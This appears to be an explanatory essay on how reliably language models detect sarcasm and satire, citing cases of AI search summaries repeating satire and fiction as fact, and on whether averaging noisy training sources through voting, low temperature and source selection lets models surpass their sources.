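The best evidence that models have improved comes from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), which tested 59 inexpensive models in September 2025. The models had to classify 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research as sarcastic criticism, sincere criticism, sincere praise, questions or descriptions of procedure. Half of the posts were sarcastic remarks that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misclassified.

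Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 500 of these remarks correctly, and GPT-5 mini got 99% of them right. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, got 4% right. Models also disagreed about individual posts. One post enthusiastically praises a mindfulness trial that raised students' scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and only 11 of the 59 models called it sarcastic. The wording is positive throughout, so a reader has to know that 0.8 points is a tiny improvement to recognise the sarcasm.

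These near-perfect scores apply only to clear cases, because a post entered the collection only if three stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) gave it the same label. Haman then checked every label himself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the posts, so the collection may favour the kind of sarcasm that language models write. In nearly all of the sarcastic posts, someone lavishes praise on weak evidence.

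*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026) reports less favourable results. Models had to decide whether Romanian sentences that mix in words from another language were satirical.

| Model | Serious sentences called satirical | Satirical sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.5% | 10.1% |
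| Gemma 4 31B | 40.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, after finetuning | 22.2% | 21.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed far fewer satirical sentences than GPT-5 mini, but it also mislabelled many more non-satirical sentences as satire. If half of the sentences were satirical, the two models would misclassify about 29% and 30% of all sentences. The main difference is that GPT-6 Luna labels more sentences as satire. Finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) improved Gemma 4 more than changing the prompt did.

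False alarms matter more outside the test, because most text isn't satire. If 10 out of 1,000 sentences were satirical, GPT-6 Luna, with its error rates from this test, would catch nine of them and wrongly flag 480 sincere ones. Using it to remove satire from a collection of documents would also remove almost half of the sincere text.

As of late 2026, even cheap models recognise obvious sarcasm in English, which GPT-3.5 could not do. They remain unreliable on single sentences in a less common mixture of languages. Neither result covers the strongest current models, because Haman chose cheap ones and the Romanian test used GPT-6 Luna and smaller systems. The strongest models would probably score higher, but some of the remaining errors come from the tests themselves.

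### What the labels measure

People disagree about sarcasm, which limits how well any model can score. After the annotators of Sarc7 had settled on their labels, Gao, Jeong and colleagues had a fifth person label every line again. Agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for this task, but it means a careful human reader would also have received a mediocre score. Haman cites a 2025 comparison in which both people and models judged sarcasm unreliably.

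Some of the disagreement arises because the text leaves out information readers need. "Great game last night" is sincere or sarcastic depending on the score and which team the writer supports. The writer's followers may know both, but an annotator sees only the four words. In speech, tone of voice often shows which is meant, and Gao, Jeong and colleagues suggest that its absence helps explain the poor results on polite, deadpan and brooding sarcasm. People presumably add #sarcasm when they fear readers would otherwise miss it, so removing the hashtag from the SemEval tweets also takes away a clue the writer thought was necessary.

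Readers with different habits of speech can also interpret the same phrase differently. "Not bad" can be high praise in Britain but lukewarm elsewhere, and "with respect" can introduce an insult. Haman notes that annotators' backgrounds systematically influence their judgments. If all the annotators come from one place, a model can be marked wrong for correctly understanding a writer from another.

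A label may also record what readers noticed rather than what the writer meant. Suppose the writers of 100 tweets meant 50 of them ironically, and readers miss 15 of these and wrongly see irony in five of the sincere ones. Scored against the readers' labels, a model that correctly identified every writer's intention would get 80%, while a model that made exactly the readers' mistakes would get 100%. Labels from the writers themselves, as in iSarcasm, would reverse these scores, but they include jokes that nobody else could have recognised. A language model learns from both the writer's intention, which matters for learning what writers believe, and readers' impressions, which matter more for predicting how people will reply.

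The user's definition of irony may also differ from the one the model has learned. Casanova and colleagues studied this problem mainly with insults and hate speech. Adding a definition or examples to the prompt corrected only 35% of the nine models' classification errors. Giving a model the wrong definition changed its answers but did not lower its stated confidence. If the same holds for irony, a model's high stated confidence doesn't show that it is using the user's definition.

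### Glue, rocks and a volcano

The best-known failures to recognise jokes come from AI Overviews in Google's search engine. Google made the feature available to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and people soon began to share its absurd answers, including a tip to put glue on pizza. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced that tip to a Reddit user called Fucksmith. Google pays Reddit the $60 million each year for access to its data.

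Other answers came from professional satirists. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that AI Overviews were recommending that people eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from The Onion. According to one answer quoted by Fortune, the right rocks contain minerals important for health. For a few days, AI Overviews also answered questions about an eruption of Mount Rainier, a volcano near Seattle, using a 2022 story from the local satire site The Needling. According to GeekWire, the story's headline had geologists promising that the volcano would not erupt during your lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". A summary that left out those last few words would lose the joke and falsely reassure people about a real danger.

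Google replied that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in hot cars and smoking during pregnancy. It attributed the genuine errors to misread questions and nuances of language, and to a shortage of good pages on some subjects. It then made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on the use of satire and humour, and less reliance on posts by ordinary users where these could give misleading advice. These measures mostly control which questions get a summary and which pages the model receives, so they could reduce such errors even if the model became no better at understanding jokes.

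The advice to put glue on pizza came from a retrieved page, so the answer doesn't show that the model had learned it from Reddit during training. Google designed the feature to "only show information that is backed up by top web results". The glue tip met this requirement because a page recommending glue existed.

The screenshots don't show how the model would have answered the same question without the retrieved page, so we can't tell from them what it had learned in training. Its training text presumably contained thousands of pizza recipes without glue, so it would probably have suggested something like less sauce or drier cheese. The screenshots do show that the system failed to recognise a joke, because it retrieved the text and still presented it as advice. The fault could lie with the search system for choosing the page, with the model for misreading it, or with instructions that told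 the model to report what the page said.

### Later cases

The problem continued after Google's changes. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* (February 2025) reported that the feature, when asked whether tripe is kosher, had answered that it depended on the religion of the cow. A reader traced the line to a joke in the FAQ on a tripe promoters' website. Google was giving a correct answer by the time the blog post appeared.

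On 1 April 2025, the journalist Ben Black found that AI Overviews was presenting his 2020 April Fools' story as real. In the story, Guinness World Records recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for its roundabouts. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* recounts that Black marked the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it. A national news site copied it anyway and never took it down, and a website for learner drivers repeated the claim. A reader who found only the copies would not have seen Black's correction. A software company had likewise republished The Onion's story about rocks.

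In other cases the satire was still on its original site. In June 2025, AI answers from both Google and Meta stated that Cape Breton Island, in Canada, was getting a time zone 12 minutes ahead of the rest of Nova Scotia. According to Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025), both answers were based on a story in The Beaverton, a Canadian satirical publication, and Google's cited it. Two days after the story's writer posted about the answers, Google's had disappeared. The Decoder describes a similar error in which AI Overviews presented "Kyloren syndrome" as a medical fact and cited the parody paper that had invented it. The syndrome, named after a Star Wars villain, was invented as a joke, whereas researchers invented the disease bixonimania to test whether chatbots would repeat it.

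The largest group of cases from 2026 involves fiction. The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers write horror stories in the form of dry scientific files about monsters and haunted objects. In *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, Harrison Dupré found at least 20 entries that AI Overviews described as real. One was a severed head that walks along the seabed like a crab. Another was a toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, and the AI Overview described it in the first person.

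A frightened child who searched for "SCP-565" would need to be told that it is fiction, and the website states plainly that its entries are invented. Most people who search for the name are probably fans who want a summary of the story, though, and a fan might well write one without repeating that it is fiction. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that some of the answers did call the creatures fictional when another outlet repeated the searches.

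Some strange answers don't come from jokes on the web. Willison (2025) made up the phrase "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and asked AI Overviews what it meant. The system explained it as if it were an established saying. There was no satire for it to misread, so it invented the explanation itself.

These cases don't show how often AI Overviews mistake satire for fact. People notice and share the funniest errors, Google corrects many of them within days, and nobody counts the satirical pages that the system handles correctly. Measurements of its general accuracy don't show this either. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis which found that one claim in nine had no support in the source cited for it. The wrong answer about Cape Breton would have passed such a check, because it reported its source faithfully.

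People also mistake satire for fact. yourkenora.ca's *Canadian satire writer fools Time Magazine with made up quote* reports that a satire writer for The Beaverton invented a quote from the American ambassador to Canada about how easy it would be to impose 500% steel tariffs on the country. Time magazine printed it as fact. Anyone who then looked for a second source would have found the invented quote in a reputable magazine.

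## Why would averaging many unreliable sources give accurate answers?

For well-known facts, a model's training text contains thousands of accounts. One writer may repeat another's mistake, but they seldom all make the same one. If a hundred people try to recall the year of a treaty, those who remember it will name the same year, while those who don't will name many different ones, so the correct year can be the most common answer even if most of the hundred are wrong.

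This is the main reason to hope that a language model could be more accurate than the text it learned from. The argument has four premises:

1. On any given question, each source is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
2. The sources err independently, so one writer's mistake doesn't make it more likely that another writer will make the same one.
3. The model learns from all of the sources, and its probabilities reflect how often they give each answer.
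4. The model's output follows the most common answer.

If all of these hold, the model will usually be right about anything that enough people have written about. The mathematics behind this began with the study of juries, long before language models existed.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that the votes are independent and that each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As such a group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may come up mostly wrong, but a large number will almost certainly come up mostly right.

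Suppose each member is right with probability 0.6. In a group of three, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, only slightly more often than one person. In a group of 101, about 61 members will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer members are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time.

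The table shows how likely the majority is to be right in several groups. The figures for 0.6 and 0.51 come from List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), and those for 0.4 follow by symmetry.

| Probability that each member is right | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 2% | Almost 0% |

The bottom row shows that a vote magnifies whatever tendency the members have. If each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and adding members makes a wrong answer more likely.

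Real crowds gain much less from voting than the theorem suggests. For *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. A typical person was right about 62% of the time. If their errors had been independent and every claim equally hard, a majority of 11 people would have been right about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99% of the time. The majority's actual accuracy only approached 70% with ten or more people per claim.

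The crowd fell short partly because people draw on overlapping evidence, so their errors are correlated. Even with an average accuracy of 62%, most people can also be wrong about some claims. If the majority were right about 70% of the claims and wrong about the other 30%, even an infinitely large crowd would be right only 70% of the time. The Stanford entry describes a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a limit set by how often the available evidence supports the right answer.

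Counting votes also ignores how confident each rater is. Stinson and colleagues had asked for probabilities, and averaging 100 of them per claim gave the right answer about 75% of the time. A method that gives more weight to very confident ratings was right about 77% of the time.

### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and few writers are right more than half the time on hard ones. Plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority, can still find the right answer. List and Goodin proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, and the votes are independent, the right answer is the most likely winner. Its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

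When people spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers, they only need to do better than guessing at random. With five possible answers, anything above 20% is enough. However, a small advantage takes many voters to show, and it matters a great deal how the errors are distributed:

| Probability of the right answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | Right answer wins, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
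| 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 97% |
| 40% | 35%, 25% | 69% |
| 34% | 33%, 33% | 36% |

The voters in the second row are right more often than those in the first, but the group does much worse because one wrong answer is almost as popular as the right one. The right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer matters more than the share of voters who are right. Voting therefore works better on questions where people's errors scatter, such as an exact date, than on questions where many people are drawn to the same wrong answer.

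The same arithmetic can make a model look better than it is. Krestnikov considers a test that compares the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose half of the training examples give the right answer, and the other half are split equally among N different errors. A model that only copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N, so it passes every comparison when N is at least 2. The right answer has no such advantage when the errors are coherent.

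This process is closer to voting, though people often call it averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats the averaging of numbers separately. If people's estimates are independent and neither too high nor too low on average, the mean approaches the true value as the group grows, even if nobody in the group named that value. But if half of a language model's sources give a river's length as 300 km and half as 500 km, a model that copies them will answer 300 or 500, not the mean of 400.

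### Do neural networks count the votes?

Each training example slightly changes a network's parameters rather than adding to a tally of what sources wrote, so whether errors cancel depends on how these changes add up. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) studied this in image recognition in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They took collections of labelled images and added many copies of the images with randomly chosen labels.

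In their most extreme test, Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for every correct one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, each image had on average 11 correct labels and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. The network still recognised about 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection with ten kinds of object, another network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. They explain that the changes caused by random labels roughly cancel out, which leaves a small but consistent push towards the right answer.

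The network needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grew. To recognise 90% of the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000. A language model's training text may not contain nearly enough correct statements of a rare fact for the model to learn it amid so much noise.

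Errors didn't have to be evenly spread. In another test, Rolnick and colleagues added 20 randomly drawn labels for every correct one, and made some wrong digits more likely to be drawn than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, as the plurality theorem would suggest. Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that when errors are evenly spread, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the proportion of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the 89% of labels that were wrong in the most extreme MNIST test.

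Language models don't always come close to this ideal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) tested three small or older models on reviews that were either positive or negative. The researchers reversed some of the training labels and measured accuracy after finetuning.

| Model | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 91% | 76% |
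| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94% | 91% | 58% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94% | 92% | 85% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the right label still had a majority of 60 to 40. A system that followed the majority perfectly would have lost no accuracy, but Qwen2 did little better than chance. One likely reason is that a network can memorise individual examples as well as learn the pattern behind them. Li and Sen cite earlier research in which networks learned the clean patterns first and memorised the wrong labels later, so further training can undo some of the benefit of averaging.

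Scattered errors also did harm when Li and Sen replaced the answers to reading questions with random answers to other questions. Llama-2's score fell from 86 to 74 with 40% of the answers replaced, but to 52 with only 30% replaced, so the individual figures are not very dependable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) points out that Li and Sen did not vary the structure of the wrong labels, which makes it hard to tell how much more harm errors do when they agree.

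Pretraining seems more robust, at least to nonsense. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text mixed with randomly chosen tokens. When a fifth of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. But random tokens are an easier problem than false statements. A sentence with the wrong date looks just like one with the right date, while random tokens look nothing like English, so a model can learn to predict gibberish after gibberish and sentences after sentences.

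### Why copying the sources is not enough

A model that has learned perfectly how often its sources give each answer still has to turn those frequencies into an answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this step determines whether the model can outperform the people it learned from. They call it "transcendence" when a model's average score is higher than that of its best single source.

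In their simplest setting, a question comes up and one of k sources, chosen at random, answers it. All the sources are equally likely to answer any question. With unlimited training data, the model that minimises the cross-entropy loss reproduces the mixture, so the probability it gives an answer is the average of the probabilities with which the sources would give it. If R₁, …, Rₖ are the sources' average scores, the model's score is

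(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k.

A model that samples from the learned probabilities is as accurate as its sources are on average, so it is never more accurate than its best source. If three sources are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, just as if it had picked one of them at random for each question.

More training doesn't help, because the model is already doing exactly what the loss rewards. Adding more sources of the same quality doesn't help either, because sampling at a temperature of 1 is like asking one randomly chosen member of a group, while Condorcet's theorem is about a group that counts its votes before answering.

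### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the temperature changes this. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

new probability of answer i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …).

Suppose that 40% of writers give the true answer and that the others make six different errors, at 10% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability, so the true answer's new probability is

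0.40² / (0.40² + 6 × 0.10²) = 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73.

| Temperature | Probability of the true answer | Probability of each error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The model learned the same proportions in every row of the table, and most of its sources were wrong. Near a temperature of zero, the software always picks the answer with the most support, which amounts to a plurality vote among the sources.

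Lowering the temperature favors the most common answer, whether or not it is true. In the earlier example of 100 writers, where 60 agreed on a wrong answer and 25 gave the true one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the true answer's probability from 25% to 14%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature lets a model surpass its best source exactly when always choosing the most probable answer would do so. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but it gives the same result near zero.) They describe two cases where this works. In the first, a single source knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. A model trained on this source alone can outperform it, because the random answers are spread out and the right answer remains the most probable. In the second, each source is reliable in its own field and guesses at random elsewhere.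 The guesses on any question are spread across the possible answers, so the one informed source is enough to make the right answer the most probable.

Combining sources can help even when each is usually wrong. Suppose one writer gives the true answer 45% of the time and otherwise overestimates it, always by the same amount. A second writer is also right 45% of the time but otherwise underestimates it by a fixed amount. A low-temperature model trained on either writer alone would always be wrong, because it would pick that writer's most common answer. In an equal mixture of the two, 45% of the answers are true and each error makes up only 27.5%, so a model trained on both would always pick the true answer.

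In ordinary text, a model at zero temperature can still give a minority answer, because the software applies the temperature to each token and not to whole answers. Suppose 60% of writers correctly date an event to 12 March, half of them writing "12 March" and half "March 12", while 40% write "14 March". If each number and the month are single tokens, the most probable first token is "14", and the model will give the wrong date. One can avoid this by sampling many answers and counting together those that mean the same thing, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure confidence. After post-training, an assistant's most probable answer may also differ from the one most writers gave.

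### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure strength and the quality of a move doesn't depend on opinion. They used about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data included the moves and result of each game, but no board, rules or ratings.

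The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program whose strength on Lichess they had already measured. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, up to 1.5.

At the lowest temperature, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model's rating was a large improvement over its sources, since a player rated 1500 can expect to score roughly 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

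Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose the best move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

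A similar effect appeared earlier in Maia, a set of chess bots that imitate people at particular levels. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* notes that each bot plays better than the players it learned from, and compares the weakest bot to "a committee of 1100-rated players".

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sources were not varied enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between a player rated 1500 and a stronger one. Most players rated 1500 would then lack something they need to reach 2000, and a vote among them could not supply it.

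To test this, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied less as the maximum rating rose, which fits the explanation. But the comparison involves only three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Stronger players may also vary less because they more often find the same good move. Since the other two models both stopped at about 1500, part of the explanation may be a limit on how well a model this small can play without seeing the board.

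After about 15 moves, a chess model is usually in a position that nobody in its training data has faced, so there are no earlier moves from that position to average. It has to use what players did in similar positions. Language models are likewise asked questions in wording that isn't in their training data, and can draw on related text. This works for facts that fit a pattern, but a birthday that appears once in the training text has only one source, and other people's birthdays don't help.

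Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved the scores of language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. But the passage usually contains the answer, so the result mainly shows that low temperature reduces mistakes in reading. It is weaker evidence that a model can recover a fact from sources that disagree. The researchers say that their results are about removing errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

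### Other ways to surpass one's sources

A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which few people could do equally well. Voting doesn't explain this, because most people have never written about cryptography. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can outperform every individual it learned from.

| Name | What the model does | What the training text needs |
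|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Removes the sources' individual mistakes | Many sources on the same question, with uncorrelated errors |
| Skill selection | Relies on different sources for different subjects | People who write more about what they know best |
| Skill generalisation | Combines facts that no single source knew together | Varied wording and many examples of combined facts |

They tested each with an invented world. A program kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated writers then wrote paragraphs about this world, each drawing on their own mixture of true and false beliefs. The false beliefs were plausible in form, such as naming the wrong country.

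In the denoising experiment, each writer knew the same proportion of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. Abreu and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs by these writers. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, because the writers who were wrong disagreed about the false answer. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single writer.

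Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof that copying never beats the best source assumes that all sources are equally likely to write about any question. Suppose instead that a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about cryptography, and that a cryptographer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the material in their own field, a model that copies the proportions will be right

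0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

of the time, without any vote. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where rₐ and r_b are the sources' scores on a question, gₐ and g_b are the probabilities that each is the one who wrote about it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better source on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally about everything, the left side would be zero and the advantage would disappear.

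In the matching experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the writers kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, writers never wrote about areas they knew nothing about. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts. The stricter the writers were, the more accurate the model was, partly because stricter writers put fewer errors into the text. Whether a model can give better sources extra weight when worse ones write just as much is a separate question.

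Generalisation, which meant combining facts known to different writers, was harder. For example, one writer might know where a composer was born and another might know which river runs through that town, but nobody knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model the single facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that individual writers did know. The model then answered 34% of the new combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

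When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Naming the town first splits the problem into two questions, each of which some writer has already answered. But the writers stated only true facts in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well a model can combine facts from unreliable text. Errors would presumably add up. If a model recovered each fact 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get both right only 64% of the time.

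## Where does the averaging argument fail?

Averaging removes errors only if they are independent, and writers' errors often aren't. People read the same books, repeat the same stories and copy each other's web pages. If thousands of them pick up the same mistake, a system that only counts answers can't distinguish it from a fact that thousands of people know.

### What correlated sources are worth

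Suppose n people estimate the length of a river. Each estimate has variance s², and any two have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Each error can be split into a shared part with variance rs² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part might come from an old map that everyone consulted. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by n but doesn't reduce the shared part.

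The average of n independent estimates would have variance s²/n, so the average of n correlated estimates is only as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r.

| Correlation | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
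| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When sources' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a million sources are equivalent to no more than five independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of language models that judge answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine models that had judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

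Copying can do even more damage to a vote. Suppose 1,000 web pages give the date of a battle. A writer who looks it up independently is right 35% of the time, and the wrong dates are scattered over many years. If everyone worked independently, the right date would get about 350 votes and win easily. Now suppose that 300 of the pages copy their date from one other page. If that page is wrong, its date gets about 300 votes, and the right date gets about 245 from the remaining 700 writers. The right date wins only if the copied page is right, which happens 35% of the time, so a vote of all 1,000 pages is no more reliable than a single page.

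Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training text, but this doesn't catch rewritten claims. For example, a website for learner drivers published a rewritten version of the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts.

### When the most common answer is wrong

A vote can also fail when nobody copies, if many people independently make the same mistake. Suppose that 45% of writers state a popular misconception, 40% state the truth, and the other 15% are split equally among three unrelated errors. A model that has learned these proportions would answer as follows:

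| Temperature | Misconception | Truth | Other errors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 24% | Almost 0% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 removes most of the scattered errors and slightly raises the chance of a true answer. Lowering it further makes the model repeat the misconception almost every time, even though the misconception leads by only five points at a temperature of 1. The share of users who get the true answer falls from four in ten at that temperature to almost none near zero. Because the model's answers are so consistent, users can't tell from them how evenly its sources were divided.

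The table assumes that the model reproduces the proportions in its training text. If training itself favoured true statements, the model could learn the truth even when false statements were slightly more common in the text.

### Does training favour the truth?

Correct answers to mathematics problems follow from a few rules, while random mistakes have to be memorised one by one, so a network might find the correct answers easier to learn. But a false rule that writers apply consistently might be just as easy to learn as a true one.

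Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 of the paired mathematics problems described earlier. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. A random slip might give 2x + 11. A coherent false rule might be to multiply only the first term in the brackets, which would always give 2x + 5.

Pairwise comparisons, which set the correct solution against a single wrong one, overstate a model's preference for the truth when errors are scattered. Krestnikov instead lists every wrong solution that the program could have generated for a problem, 12 on average, and calculates

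share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong solutions are possible. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the results for a model with 86 million parameters trained on random errors:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems on which the correct solution beats the wrong one in the training text | 87.4% |
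| Correct solution's share of probability against that one wrong solution | 77.6% |
| Correct solution's share against all possible wrong solutions | 59.0% |

Training did favour the correct solutions, but only by nine percentage points. Against a coherent false rule, the model showed no preference for the truth. The correct solution's share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when all the solutions compared were equally long. The choice of measure doesn't affect this result, because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.

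The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions at temperature zero. The 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 36% after coherent ones. Part of this gap comes from the ordinary benefit of a plurality vote.

The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first version. Krestnikov had argued that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. The main evidence was a test in which the wrong solutions came from several false rules, chosen at random for each problem. Adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at 48%, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the wrong answers between two rules.

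He also withdraws the claim that models give coherent errors more probability than the truth, because that result arose from the false solutions being slightly shorter. Finally, he withdraws the claim that models of every size favour the truth. On the main set of problems, the correct solution's share was 19% in the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, and 44% in one with 26 million. Some of this shortfall is due to poor arithmetic, since in a related test the smallest models gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers even when their training text contained no errors.

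### Errors a model can predict

Another of Krestnikov's experiments suggests that it matters whether a model can predict which mistake will appear. He kept the same list of possible wrong answers and varied how he chose among them for the training text. In one version he chose at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts he added to the correct product, so a model could learn what mistake to expect. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which was harder to learn, or a calculation with all the numbers, which no model learned.

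The table shows the correct answer's share of probability on new problems, for models with 474 million and 3.08 billion parameters. The last two rows are for comparison.

| How the text chose the wrong answer | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From the sum of three digits | 48.8% | Not tested |
| From the sum of two digits | 49.2% | Not tested |
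| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By a single false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the text | 97.2% | 99.0% |

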